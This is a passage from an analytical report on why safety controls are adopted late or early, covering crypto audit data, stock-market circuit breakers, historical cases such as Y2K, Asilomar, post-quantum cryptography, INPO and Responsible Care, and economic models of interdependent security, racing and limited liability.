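The average effect is probably weak partly because many thefts bypass the code an auditor reads. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms with 218 attacks between January 2022 and March 2026, which caused $7.76 billion in losses. Of those attacks, 105 hit projects with at least one public audit and accounted for about $4.3 billion of the losses.

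Of the victims, 48% had an audit, but judging whether audits helped also requires knowing how common they were among all the projects at risk. In Zhou's list, 73% of projects had one. If that was also the share in Beyer's period, unaudited projects were attacked almost three times as often as audited ones. If the share was instead 46%, as in the sample of Landsman and colleagues, audited projects were attacked slightly more often. Neither share is an exact comparison, because Beyer also includes cryptocurrency exchanges.

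Stolen keys caused 24% of the losses in Beyer's data, and phishing and other deception caused another 19%, most of it at Bybit. With attacks through suppliers and rigged votes included, what Beyer calls "human-vector" attacks account for 49.6% of losses. That figure is probably too low. Beyer describes the $624 million Ronin theft as a compromise of keys, but his table lists only $502 million for all human-vector losses in 2022, so he must have counted Ronin in another category. Counting it as a human-vector attack raises the share to about 58%.

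Auditors mostly reported other kinds of flaws. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing checks on inputs made up 38% of their findings, but Beyer traces only about 4% of losses to them. Auditors may be looking for the wrong flaws, or they may be catching these so well that few survive to cause a theft. Beyer's data cannot show which is true, as he acknowledges, because his two datasets cover different populations. The audit data list flaws in code that somebody paid to have reviewed, while the incident data list successful attacks on running systems, whether or not anyone had reviewed them.

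*The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) compares individual attacks from the first half of 2026 with audit reports. It found public audits for 68 of 135 attacked projects. Of those 68, 46 were attacked through something no auditor had been asked to review, such as a signing key, a website or a later version of the code. Another 20 were attacked through audited code, and two cases were unclear. Attacks outside the audits' scope accounted for 94% of the money lost by the 68 projects, or 72% without the two largest thefts, from KelpDAO and a trading platform called Drift. When an attack came through audited code, the most relevant audit was typically 18 months old.

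Beyer and two of the 2026 dataset's three authors each work for an audit firm, which gives them a commercial reason to conclude that audits are sound but should cover more. The case-by-case count is still useful because it relies on published reports that others can check. But as Gattermayer and colleagues state, it does not measure how well audits work, because it includes no projects that escaped attack.

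Testing a control against past attacks avoids bias from who chooses to buy it. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2023) tested five automated flaw-finding tools against 127 real attacks. According to Beyer's summary, the tools would have prevented only a minority of the attacks.

### Buying protection against the last theft

Landsman and colleagues also tested whether large hacks lead other projects to buy audits. They compared projects launched in the six months before and after each of six large hacks between August 2021 and December 2023. After the hacks, projects with oracles became 5 percentage points more likely than others to hire a top-tier auditor and 5 points less likely to hire a lesser one. This change began only around the fourth month. Projects running on several blockchains showed no clear change, although most of the six hacks were thefts from bridges.

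A project's own loss had a stronger effect. Within six months of a hack, the probability that the victim started a bounty programme rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, from a base of about 10%. These results fit the case histories, in which firms act after another firm's disaster and more readily after their own.

Firms did not always buy protection against the kind of attack that had occurred. In the Ronin hack, one of the six, there was no bug for an auditor to find. The estimates pool all six events, so they do not show how projects reacted to Ronin alone. Across the market, Beyer counts 2,526 published audit findings in 2022 and 7,412 in 2024, while the share of losses from human-vector attacks rose from 17% (39% including Ronin) to 75%. Part of the growth in findings came from more firms publishing their reports, but published code review still grew quickly in the years when most of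 the stolen money was lost in other ways.

Many projects also had an emergency pause, crypto's version of a trading halt, but a person usually has to trigger it. Of 183 attacked projects that Zhou and colleagues examined, 87 could pause. Only 51 did so within 48 hours, 25 of them within six hours and one within the first hour. The model that produced a 105-fold cut in bridge losses assumed a stop after one hour, which was very optimistic given this record.

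The same researchers fitted a statistical model to the attacks and found that faster pauses and prompt disclosure were associated with less harm. They found no strong evidence of such an association for having an audit or merely being able to pause (p = 0.21). Because the model covers only projects that had already suffered an attack, it cannot show whether audits prevent attacks.

### Trading halts and the magnet effect

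Stock exchanges halt trading automatically, so nobody has to notice the emergency in time. The main doubt about these halts is that traders know exactly where the trigger is. Suppose a fund wants to sell $100 million of shares during the afternoon. The index is down 6%, and trading will stop if the fall reaches 7%. If the fund waits, it may be unable to sell, so it sells at once. Other funds do the same, and their sales push the fall to 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the trigger seems to pull the price towards it. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) traces the idea to a theoretical model by Subrahmanyam, in which a nearby trigger can make prices swing more and increase trading.

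*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect of circuit breakers on a whole market. Investors in the model trade partly to share risk, and a halt prevents them from adjusting their holdings. As the price nears the trigger, volatility rises sharply, trading surges and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. The 2017 version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, showed that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices and that its presence makes the price more likely to reach the trigger. A circuit breaker can therefore do harm even on days when it never halts trading, and a study that looks only at days with halts would miss this.

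In the model, halts can help or harm investors' welfare, depending on how much of their trading is to share risk and how much is irrational speculation, according to the abstract of a draft reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare a market panic to a bank run and call halts the standard tool against such panics, but also "ill-understood and understudied".

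Chen and colleagues report that their own data support the model's predictions. Those predictions are difficult to test, because a market that is down 6% would usually be volatile with or without a trigger at 7%. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and also some of the largest losses. The halts may have increased the losses, or those markets may have differed in other ways.

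China's halts of January 2016 look more like an example of the magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the two days when trading stopped and concluded that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. Two days under one unusual design give little basis for generalising. Chen told MIT Sloan that China's halts were "clearly not a successful experiment", but asked whether a different design could have avoided the result.

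### The four halts of March 2020

The four American trading halts of March 2020 were a better test. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, studied them using detailed records of trades and quoted prices. According to Global Trading, its researchers took shares near the cut-off for membership of the S&P 500 and compared returns, volatility, trading costs and the balance of buy and sell orders before and after each halt. On average, returns steadied when trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Traders had also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell.

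This is direct evidence against the magnet effect, but it comes from very little trading. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, so traders had almost no time to watch the index approach the trigger. Later trading on 16 March also suggests the effect was not strong, since a strong one would probably have pushed the index to the second trigger, and it closed about one percentage point short. However, one afternoon of trading is too little to be conclusive.

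A comparison of before and after also cannot show what the halts achieved, because a market-wide halt stops every American share at once and leaves none trading for comparison. Prices that have just fallen 7% in a few minutes might have steadied without a halt. The sources also come from parties with an interest in the answer. The WFE represents exchanges, and exchanges helped to write the official *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

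Pauses in single shares are easier to study, because other shares keep trading and there are many more pauses to compare. Moise (2023) used the same crisis to examine how these pauses affected trading costs and price accuracy. Earlier research on whether halts help, mostly on other countries or older periods, had conflicting results.

### What a delay costs

The audit studies imply very different costs for delaying an audit. In Landsman and colleagues' sample, a project had about a 4% chance of a hack in its first six months, and the average hack cost more than $20 million, so the expected loss was about $800,000. If an audit reduces the risk by a factor of 3.8, Zhou's ratio, launching without one costs about $590,000 on average, minus the auditor's fee. If an audit has no effect, which the matched comparison suggests is possible, launching without one saves the fee.

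Averages like these describe ordinary losses better than disasters. Eight of the 218 attacks in Beyer's data caused half of all the losses, so a control that stopped only the largest thefts could prevent more losses than one that stopped a hundred small ones, but its effect would hardly show up in a study that counts hacks. A sample of 4,108 projects with about 200 hacks is large enough to rule out a big effect on how often thefts happen, but too small to measure the effect on the rare theft that threatens a whole market.

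The shortage of cases is worse for market-wide halts. They stopped American trading on five days in the 31 years to the end of March 2020, and none of those days was as bad as 19 October 1987. An exchange that waits for statistical proof that market-wide halts are effective in a crash of that size will have to go through several such crashes first.

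## Controls that came first, and how voluntary programmes performed

When an early control prevents a disaster, few people write about it. A researcher who starts from disasters will therefore mostly find controls that came late, plus some early ones that failed.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty markets face the same hazard. Eight adopt a control early and twelve wait. The control always works, and the hazard strikes half the markets in each group.

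| Number of markets | Control | Hazard | What a historian of disasters finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adopted early | Strikes, and the control holds | Nothing |
| 4 | Adopted early | Never strikes | Nothing |
| 6 | Adopted after the disaster | Strikes | A disaster, then a control |
| 6 | Never adopted | Never strikes | Nothing |

Eight of the fourteen markets that adopted the control did so before any disaster. The historian finds only the other six, which adopted it after a disaster, so controls seem always to come afterwards. If the control had failed in one of the four early markets that the hazard struck, the historian would have found a seventh disaster and might have concluded that early adoption is rare and useless, even though the control would have worked in the other three.

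Early action is also hard to assess, because a market where a control prevented a disaster looks just like one where none was coming. Anyone who credits an early control with preventing a disaster has to show that it would have happened without the control.

### The year-2000 repairs

Many early programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory. In 1999 a pension program could work out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 35 from 0 and get −35. The programmer Bob Bemer warned of the problem in print in 1971 and again in 1979. Most large organisations began repairs only in the mid-1990s, before the expected failures but more than twenty years after his first warning.

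Each company and agency chose its own Y2K repairs, though for many the work was not entirely voluntary. American bank regulators told banks to finish testing their most important systems by 30 June 1999, and the SEC pressed listed companies to disclose how ready they were. Nobody could postpone the deadline of 1 January 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated the national cost at about $100 billion.

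The year 2000 began with few serious computer failures. A ground station that processed American spy-satellite images broke down for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave about 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The date fault was real. Years earlier, a Michigan grocer's cash registers had crashed on credit cards that expired in 2000.

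The evidence does not establish that a disaster would have come without the repairs, or that the repairs were worth $100 billion. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less, yet had little trouble either, which suggests many repairs could have waited until something broke. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia relied less on computers and late starters could install software that suppliers had already fixed. There would still have been losses without repairs, and repair crews would have struggled if thousands of systems had failed in the same week.

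### The Asilomar limits on DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment until they better understood the risks.

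About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with limits matched to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that were binding on the research it funded but not on private companies.

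Scientists paused some experiments for about seven months, then faced years of extra equipment and paperwork. There was no external deadline, and no known disaster followed. Probably none was coming, since later tests found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the scientists could not have known the test results in advance, so it was reasonable to pause for seven months to allow time to find out. Asilomar is evidence that a profession can act before a disaster, but it is weaker evidence that acting prevented one.

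### Quantum-resistant cryptography

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical time, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly, though no such machine existed yet. The US standards agency, NIST, opened a contest for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

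The deadline for switching to quantum-resistant encryption depends on how long information must stay secret, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If a medical record must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 5 years to switch, the hospital should start 25 years before a quantum computer can break its current encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Switching won't protect the messages already collected, even if it is finished before such a computer exists.

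In 2024 the White House estimated that switching to quantum-resistant encryption would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion by 2035, excluding national security systems. An executive order in 2026 moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Google set itself a target of 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. The government made the control binding on itself and its suppliers before any known disaster, but more than thirty years after Shor's warning.

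NIST's contests are themselves a safety control, because they invite experts to attack each method before anyone depends on it. HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, was one of nine candidates that reached the third round of a later contest on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). But NIST's report said that HAWK's main challenge would be "a more complete understanding" of its fairly new security assumptions, as quoted in Preuß Mattsson's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

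Ten weeks later, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Halving a 128-bit key, for example, cuts the number of steps needed to break it by far more than half, from 2^128 to 2^64. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. After the attack appeared on NIST's public mailing list on 28 July, a cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew their method about 17 hours after the post, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

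Withdrawing HAWK quickly was easy because no customer had to replace anything, although its designers lost years of work. The withdrawal probably did not avert a disaster by itself, because HAWK might never have become a standard, and other experts might have found the weakness before it became one. The case still shows that testing before release is useful but limited, since experts had evaluated HAWK for 18 months without finding the attack.

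### The switch by Anthropic and OpenAI

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. Both had expected to spend several more years replacing the old methods in their own systems, but they now aim to finish by mid-2027, and sooner for the most critical systems, according to Anthropic (2026).

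No known law required that date, although the NSA had called for faster action three days earlier. The two companies went further than Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight technology companies, including these two, supported a faster move but set no shared deadline. Neither company published a cost. Outsiders cannot judge how likely a disaster was, because the companies are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. The companies decided before any known attack, but the control will count as adopted only when the switch is complete.

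The new standards were designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, but they were ready when AI models found a different threat to the old methods. Early preparation for one hazard can thus help with another. The new standards may also need to be replaced. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic found weaknesses in the mathematics behind two of them. The company found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

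### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979 did little measurable harm to public health, but it threatened the future of the American nuclear industry. By that December, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants. After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked.

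A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators, inspected each site every two years. INPO graded the sites from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president announced the grades to the chief executives of all 26 operators at a private meeting. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums for plants with top grades. It also required operators to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight.

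INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. Pressure from other operators failed for more than two years to produce a response that satisfied INPO, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the operator's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

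Automatic emergency shutdowns fell significantly over the following decades, and the commission credited INPO with part of the industry's improvement. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* makes the best-known case for INPO's success. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and because every operator joined INPO, which left no similar American plants outside the programme for comparison. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

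### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in October 1989 and required every member to join. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check their reports. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

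Unlike INPO, the American programme did not include most firms, so researchers could compare members with non-members. It had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business, and measured how much each firm improved from year to year.

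Members started out dirtier than similar non-members and improved more slowly. In the main comparison of firms, the gap in annual improvement was 0.045 on the study's scale (standard error 0.014), about a tenth of the usual spread in a year's results. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect. The findings therefore do not support the claim that members improved faster, but they do not firmly establish that the programme made members worse.

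In a separate comparison of the years before and after the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rate rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

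Later research tried to account for which firms chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated effect offset about four years of that decline. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average reduction, and found increases of 7% to 9% only in some tests. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found the reduction that the programme promised.

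The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. This estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by pushing firms to join. That may be wrong, since a firm under pressure might also replace old equipment and make its plant safer. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

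These findings are compatible if firms care more about some kinds of harm than others. An explosion damages the firm's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A voluntary programme can benefit its members even if they keep polluting.

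King and Lenox had hoped that outside checks would help, and the association required them from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Neither result rules out a small benefit, but an outside check may achieve little if failing it has no serious consequence.

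### Conditions behind early or effective action

The oil spill commission also described two voluntary programmes that failed. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme, then ended it in 2008 after banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated their exposure to housing. After political opposition blocked binding rules on coal ash, American electricity companies managed it under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

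| Case | Who could penalise inaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 repairs | Bank regulators and the SEC, for the firms they supervised | Few serious failures, but a disaster was not certain |
| Asilomar | NIH, through its grants | No disaster, and probably none was coming |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | Federal buyers, for their suppliers | Switch unfinished |
| INPO | NRC and the industry's insurer | Plants became safer, with no comparison group |
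| Responsible Care before 2005 | The trade association, which rarely if ever used its power | Probably fewer accidents, but no fall in pollution due to the programme |
| Investment banks' risk scheme | The SEC, but banks joined voluntarily | Failed within four years |
| Coal ash plan | No regulator with binding ash rules | A major spill |

In the cases where controls came early and worked, an outside body could impose consequences for inaction, even if it did not cover everyone. The decision-makers also stood to suffer from a failure themselves. The Y2K bug might have stopped a company's own payroll, the scientists who met at Asilomar worked with the bacteria they feared, and a nuclear operator could lose its business because of another operator's accident. A small group may find it easier to agree, as at Asilomar and INPO, but being small was not enough in the case of the investment banks.

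Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Only Responsible Care's members have been compared statistically with firms outside the programme, and the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography is still under way. The early cases are also famous, so this list may leave out lesser-known successes and voluntary programmes that lapsed unnoticed.

INPO's members had another advantage that is rare in fast-moving markets. As King and Lenox noted, government regulation limited competition among nuclear operators, so a utility that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. The brokers whom the NYSE asked to stop program trading in 1989 had no such protection, and the time they complied for shrank from two weeks to a few hours.

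## Why firms and lawmakers wait: models and experiments

Economists have modelled situations like that of the New York brokers, in which a firm's best choice about safety depends on what other firms do. In these models, sensible firms can go without a control that would benefit all of them. The models explain less well why the same firms adopt the control after a disaster. Experiments on how people learn about rare events provide better evidence on that question.

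### Protection that depends on another firm

Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) begins with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing. In December 1988 a bomb in a bag checked in at Malta passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection before it destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Fourteen years later El Al was still the only airline that screened bags transferred from other carriers.

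Their simplest model has two identical firms, each of which could suffer a loss *L*. A firm without the control has a probability *p* of suffering the loss through its own weakness. The control costs *c* and eliminates that risk. But an unprotected firm also has a probability *q* of passing a loss to the other firm, even if that firm has the control. Each firm can suffer the loss only once, as when a plane is destroyed, so a second failure adds no damage.

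If the other firm has the control, a firm that invests pays *c* and one that does not expects to lose *pL*, so it invests if *c* < *pL*. If the other firm lacks the control, investing has an expected cost of *c* + *qL*, because the other firm's failure can still cause the loss. Not investing has an expected cost of *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, because the other firm's failure matters only if the firm's own weakness has not already caused the loss. Investing is then cheaper only if *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

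The second condition is harder to meet because the other firm's failure would sometimes have caused the loss anyway, and in those cases the money spent on the control is wasted. With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2, *L* = $100 million and *c* = $9 million, the control is worth $10 million to a firm whose neighbour is protected and only $8 million to a firm whose neighbour is not. Each firm's expected costs are:

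| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | $9 million | $29 million |
| This firm does not | $10 million | $28 million |

Whether both firms invest or neither does, the outcome is stable because neither firm can save money by changing its decision alone. Each expects to lose $9 million if both invest and $28 million if neither does. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

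The price of the control determines what kind of problem the firms have:

| Cost of the control | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Below $8 million | Both invest, whatever they expect of each other |
| $8 million to $10 million | Both invest or neither does, depending on their expectations |
| $10 million to $28 million | Neither invests, though both would gain if both did |
| Above $28 million | Neither invests, and the control would cost them more than it saves |

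Between $8 million and $10 million, a believable promise is enough. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and let members refuse bags from airlines that did not comply. A supplier can have a similar effect by changing a default setting that many bridges share. Between $10 million and $28 million, a promise has little effect because each firm saves money by breaking it, whatever the other does. This prisoner's dilemma looks more like the position of the brokers who kept resuming program trading. They needed a penalty, and the exchange eventually imposed one by publishing their names.

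A small fine can be enough to make both firms invest. If the control costs $9 million, a fine of just over $1 million for going without it makes investing the better choice even for a firm that expects the other to do nothing, so both invest and neither pays the fine. If the control cost $15 million, the fine would have to exceed $7 million. Making firms liable for the harm they pass on would also work in principle, but someone has to prove where the harm came from. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed many months of forensic work to trace one bag.

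Adding more firms can make the problem much worse when one firm's failure can spread to all the others, as when a virus enters a network through one unprotected computer. In this network version, a firm surrounded by *n* − 1 unprotected firms invests only if *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)*L*. With ten unprotected neighbours and the same figures as before, the most a firm would pay for the control falls from $8 million to about $1.1 million. In the airline version it stays at about $8.2 million, because each bag carrying a bomb can reach only one of the ten.

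Cost differences between firms can help get a safety control adopted. If one firm can install the control for $7 million and the other for $9 million, the first will invest whatever the other does, and the second will then follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, worked out when a few firms' decisions can lead the rest to invest. In a more general version, they showed that the smallest group of firms able to do this is also the cheapest to persuade. A regulator with a small budget might therefore do better to subsidise a few firms than to lobby them all.

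The model fits some failures in the three markets better than others. It assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same when firms protect themselves, but thieves choose their targets. When one bridge adds signers, thieves may turn to a bridge that has not, which gives that bridge more reason to invest. The model better fits harm that spreads after a failure, such as the bad debts that the KelpDAO theft left at the lending service Aave.

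### Groups that pay to avert a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, tested a similar choice with real money. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's payments reached €120, an average of €20 each, everyone kept what they had left. If not, the students lost their remaining money with a probability that the researchers had announced at the start. The researchers tested three probabilities, each with ten groups.

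| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected sum kept if nobody pays | Sum kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The results from the 90% groups support Kunreuther and Heal's account of two stable outcomes. A student should pay if they expect the others to pay, and keep the money if they expect the others to pay nothing. Paying was five times as good as doing nothing, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. At 10%, refusing to pay was a reasonable bet, so the students' refusal isn't evidence that they failed to cooperate.

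If failure to coordinate is part of the problem, communication should help. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran a similar game in which some groups could announce non-binding pledges. When players started with equal money, 7 of 10 groups succeeded with pledges and 5 of 10 without. When some players started richer, 6 of 10 succeeded with pledges and 2 of 10 without. With so few groups, the first difference could easily be chance, but the second is stronger evidence that pledges help.

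Pledges work less well when nobody knows how much protection is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, found that groups nearly always avoided the loss when they knew the exact target. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the target was uncertain. Players could always hope that a little less would be enough, which turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Few safety controls have a known target. Binance kept its loss fund at about $1 billion for years, and the size of the shortfall became clear only after the theft of 2026.

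Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009) tested the interdependent security model more directly in *Bayesian Analysis of Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. They compared a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs to one where going unprotected only made a loss more likely, and found that people cooperated much less when the loss was a matter of chance. Players reacted both to what their partner had done and to whether they had just suffered a loss themselves. The original model does not account for this second reaction, since a rational player who already knows the odds learns nothing about them from a single loss.

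All these games leave out the people outside the group. The students were protecting their own €40, but when an exchange or a chemical plant fails, much of the harm falls on customers and neighbours. The chance to push losses onto outsiders could make cooperation harder. Firms may also deal with the same rivals for decades, which could make cooperation easier than among students who meet once, and their managers answer to shareholders, insurers and regulators. The experiments show that coordination can fail even when everyone would gain from it, but they don't measure how often firms fail in this way.

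### Racing to be first

In the interdependent security model, firms save money by skipping a control. Skipping one may also save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI and assumes that the AI would be dangerous if its builders took too few precautions.

Each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *µ*. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability equal to its *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. What the paper calls enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad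 as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *seε*/*µ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

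With *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, two rival teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five. So in this version of the model, merging teams or giving them a stake in each other's success substantially reduces the risk.

Disaster becomes more likely when all the teams know one another's skill. The leader then needs only enough of a margin to stop the second team from gambling, and it gives up safety whenever the race is close. For two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The harm in the race comes from knowing who is ahead, so this result is not an argument for secrecy about safety itself. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a firm is more willing to invest once it knows that its neighbour has.

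The model's race ends with a single winner, whereas exchanges and bridges share their markets with rivals for years, and a firm that comes second still has customers. A milder form of the mechanism is still recognisable in LayerZero's willingness to let its verifier act alone. The model has been tested far less in experiments than the shared-loss games, so its percentages are best read as illustrations of the direction of each factor's effect.

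### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Both models assume that a firm bears the full loss from its own failure, but often it does not, because it can lose no more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000 and take too little care.

A control that costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million disaster from 4% to 2% is worth its cost, because it prevents $2 million of expected harm. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes will buy the control if it has $100 million in assets, but not if it has only $30 million. The smaller firm can pay at most $30 million, so the control reduces its expected payments by only 2% of that, or $600,000.

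That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any disaster it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Without the control, the $30 million firm then expects to pay 4% of $30 million, or $1.2 million. The control costs $1 million and frees the firm from liability even if the disaster happens anyway, so the firm buys it. Shavell showed more generally that a negligence rule leads some firms to take proper care when they would take too little under strict liability. The rule still doesn't lead the poorest firms to do so, and it works only if a court can determine what proper care was.

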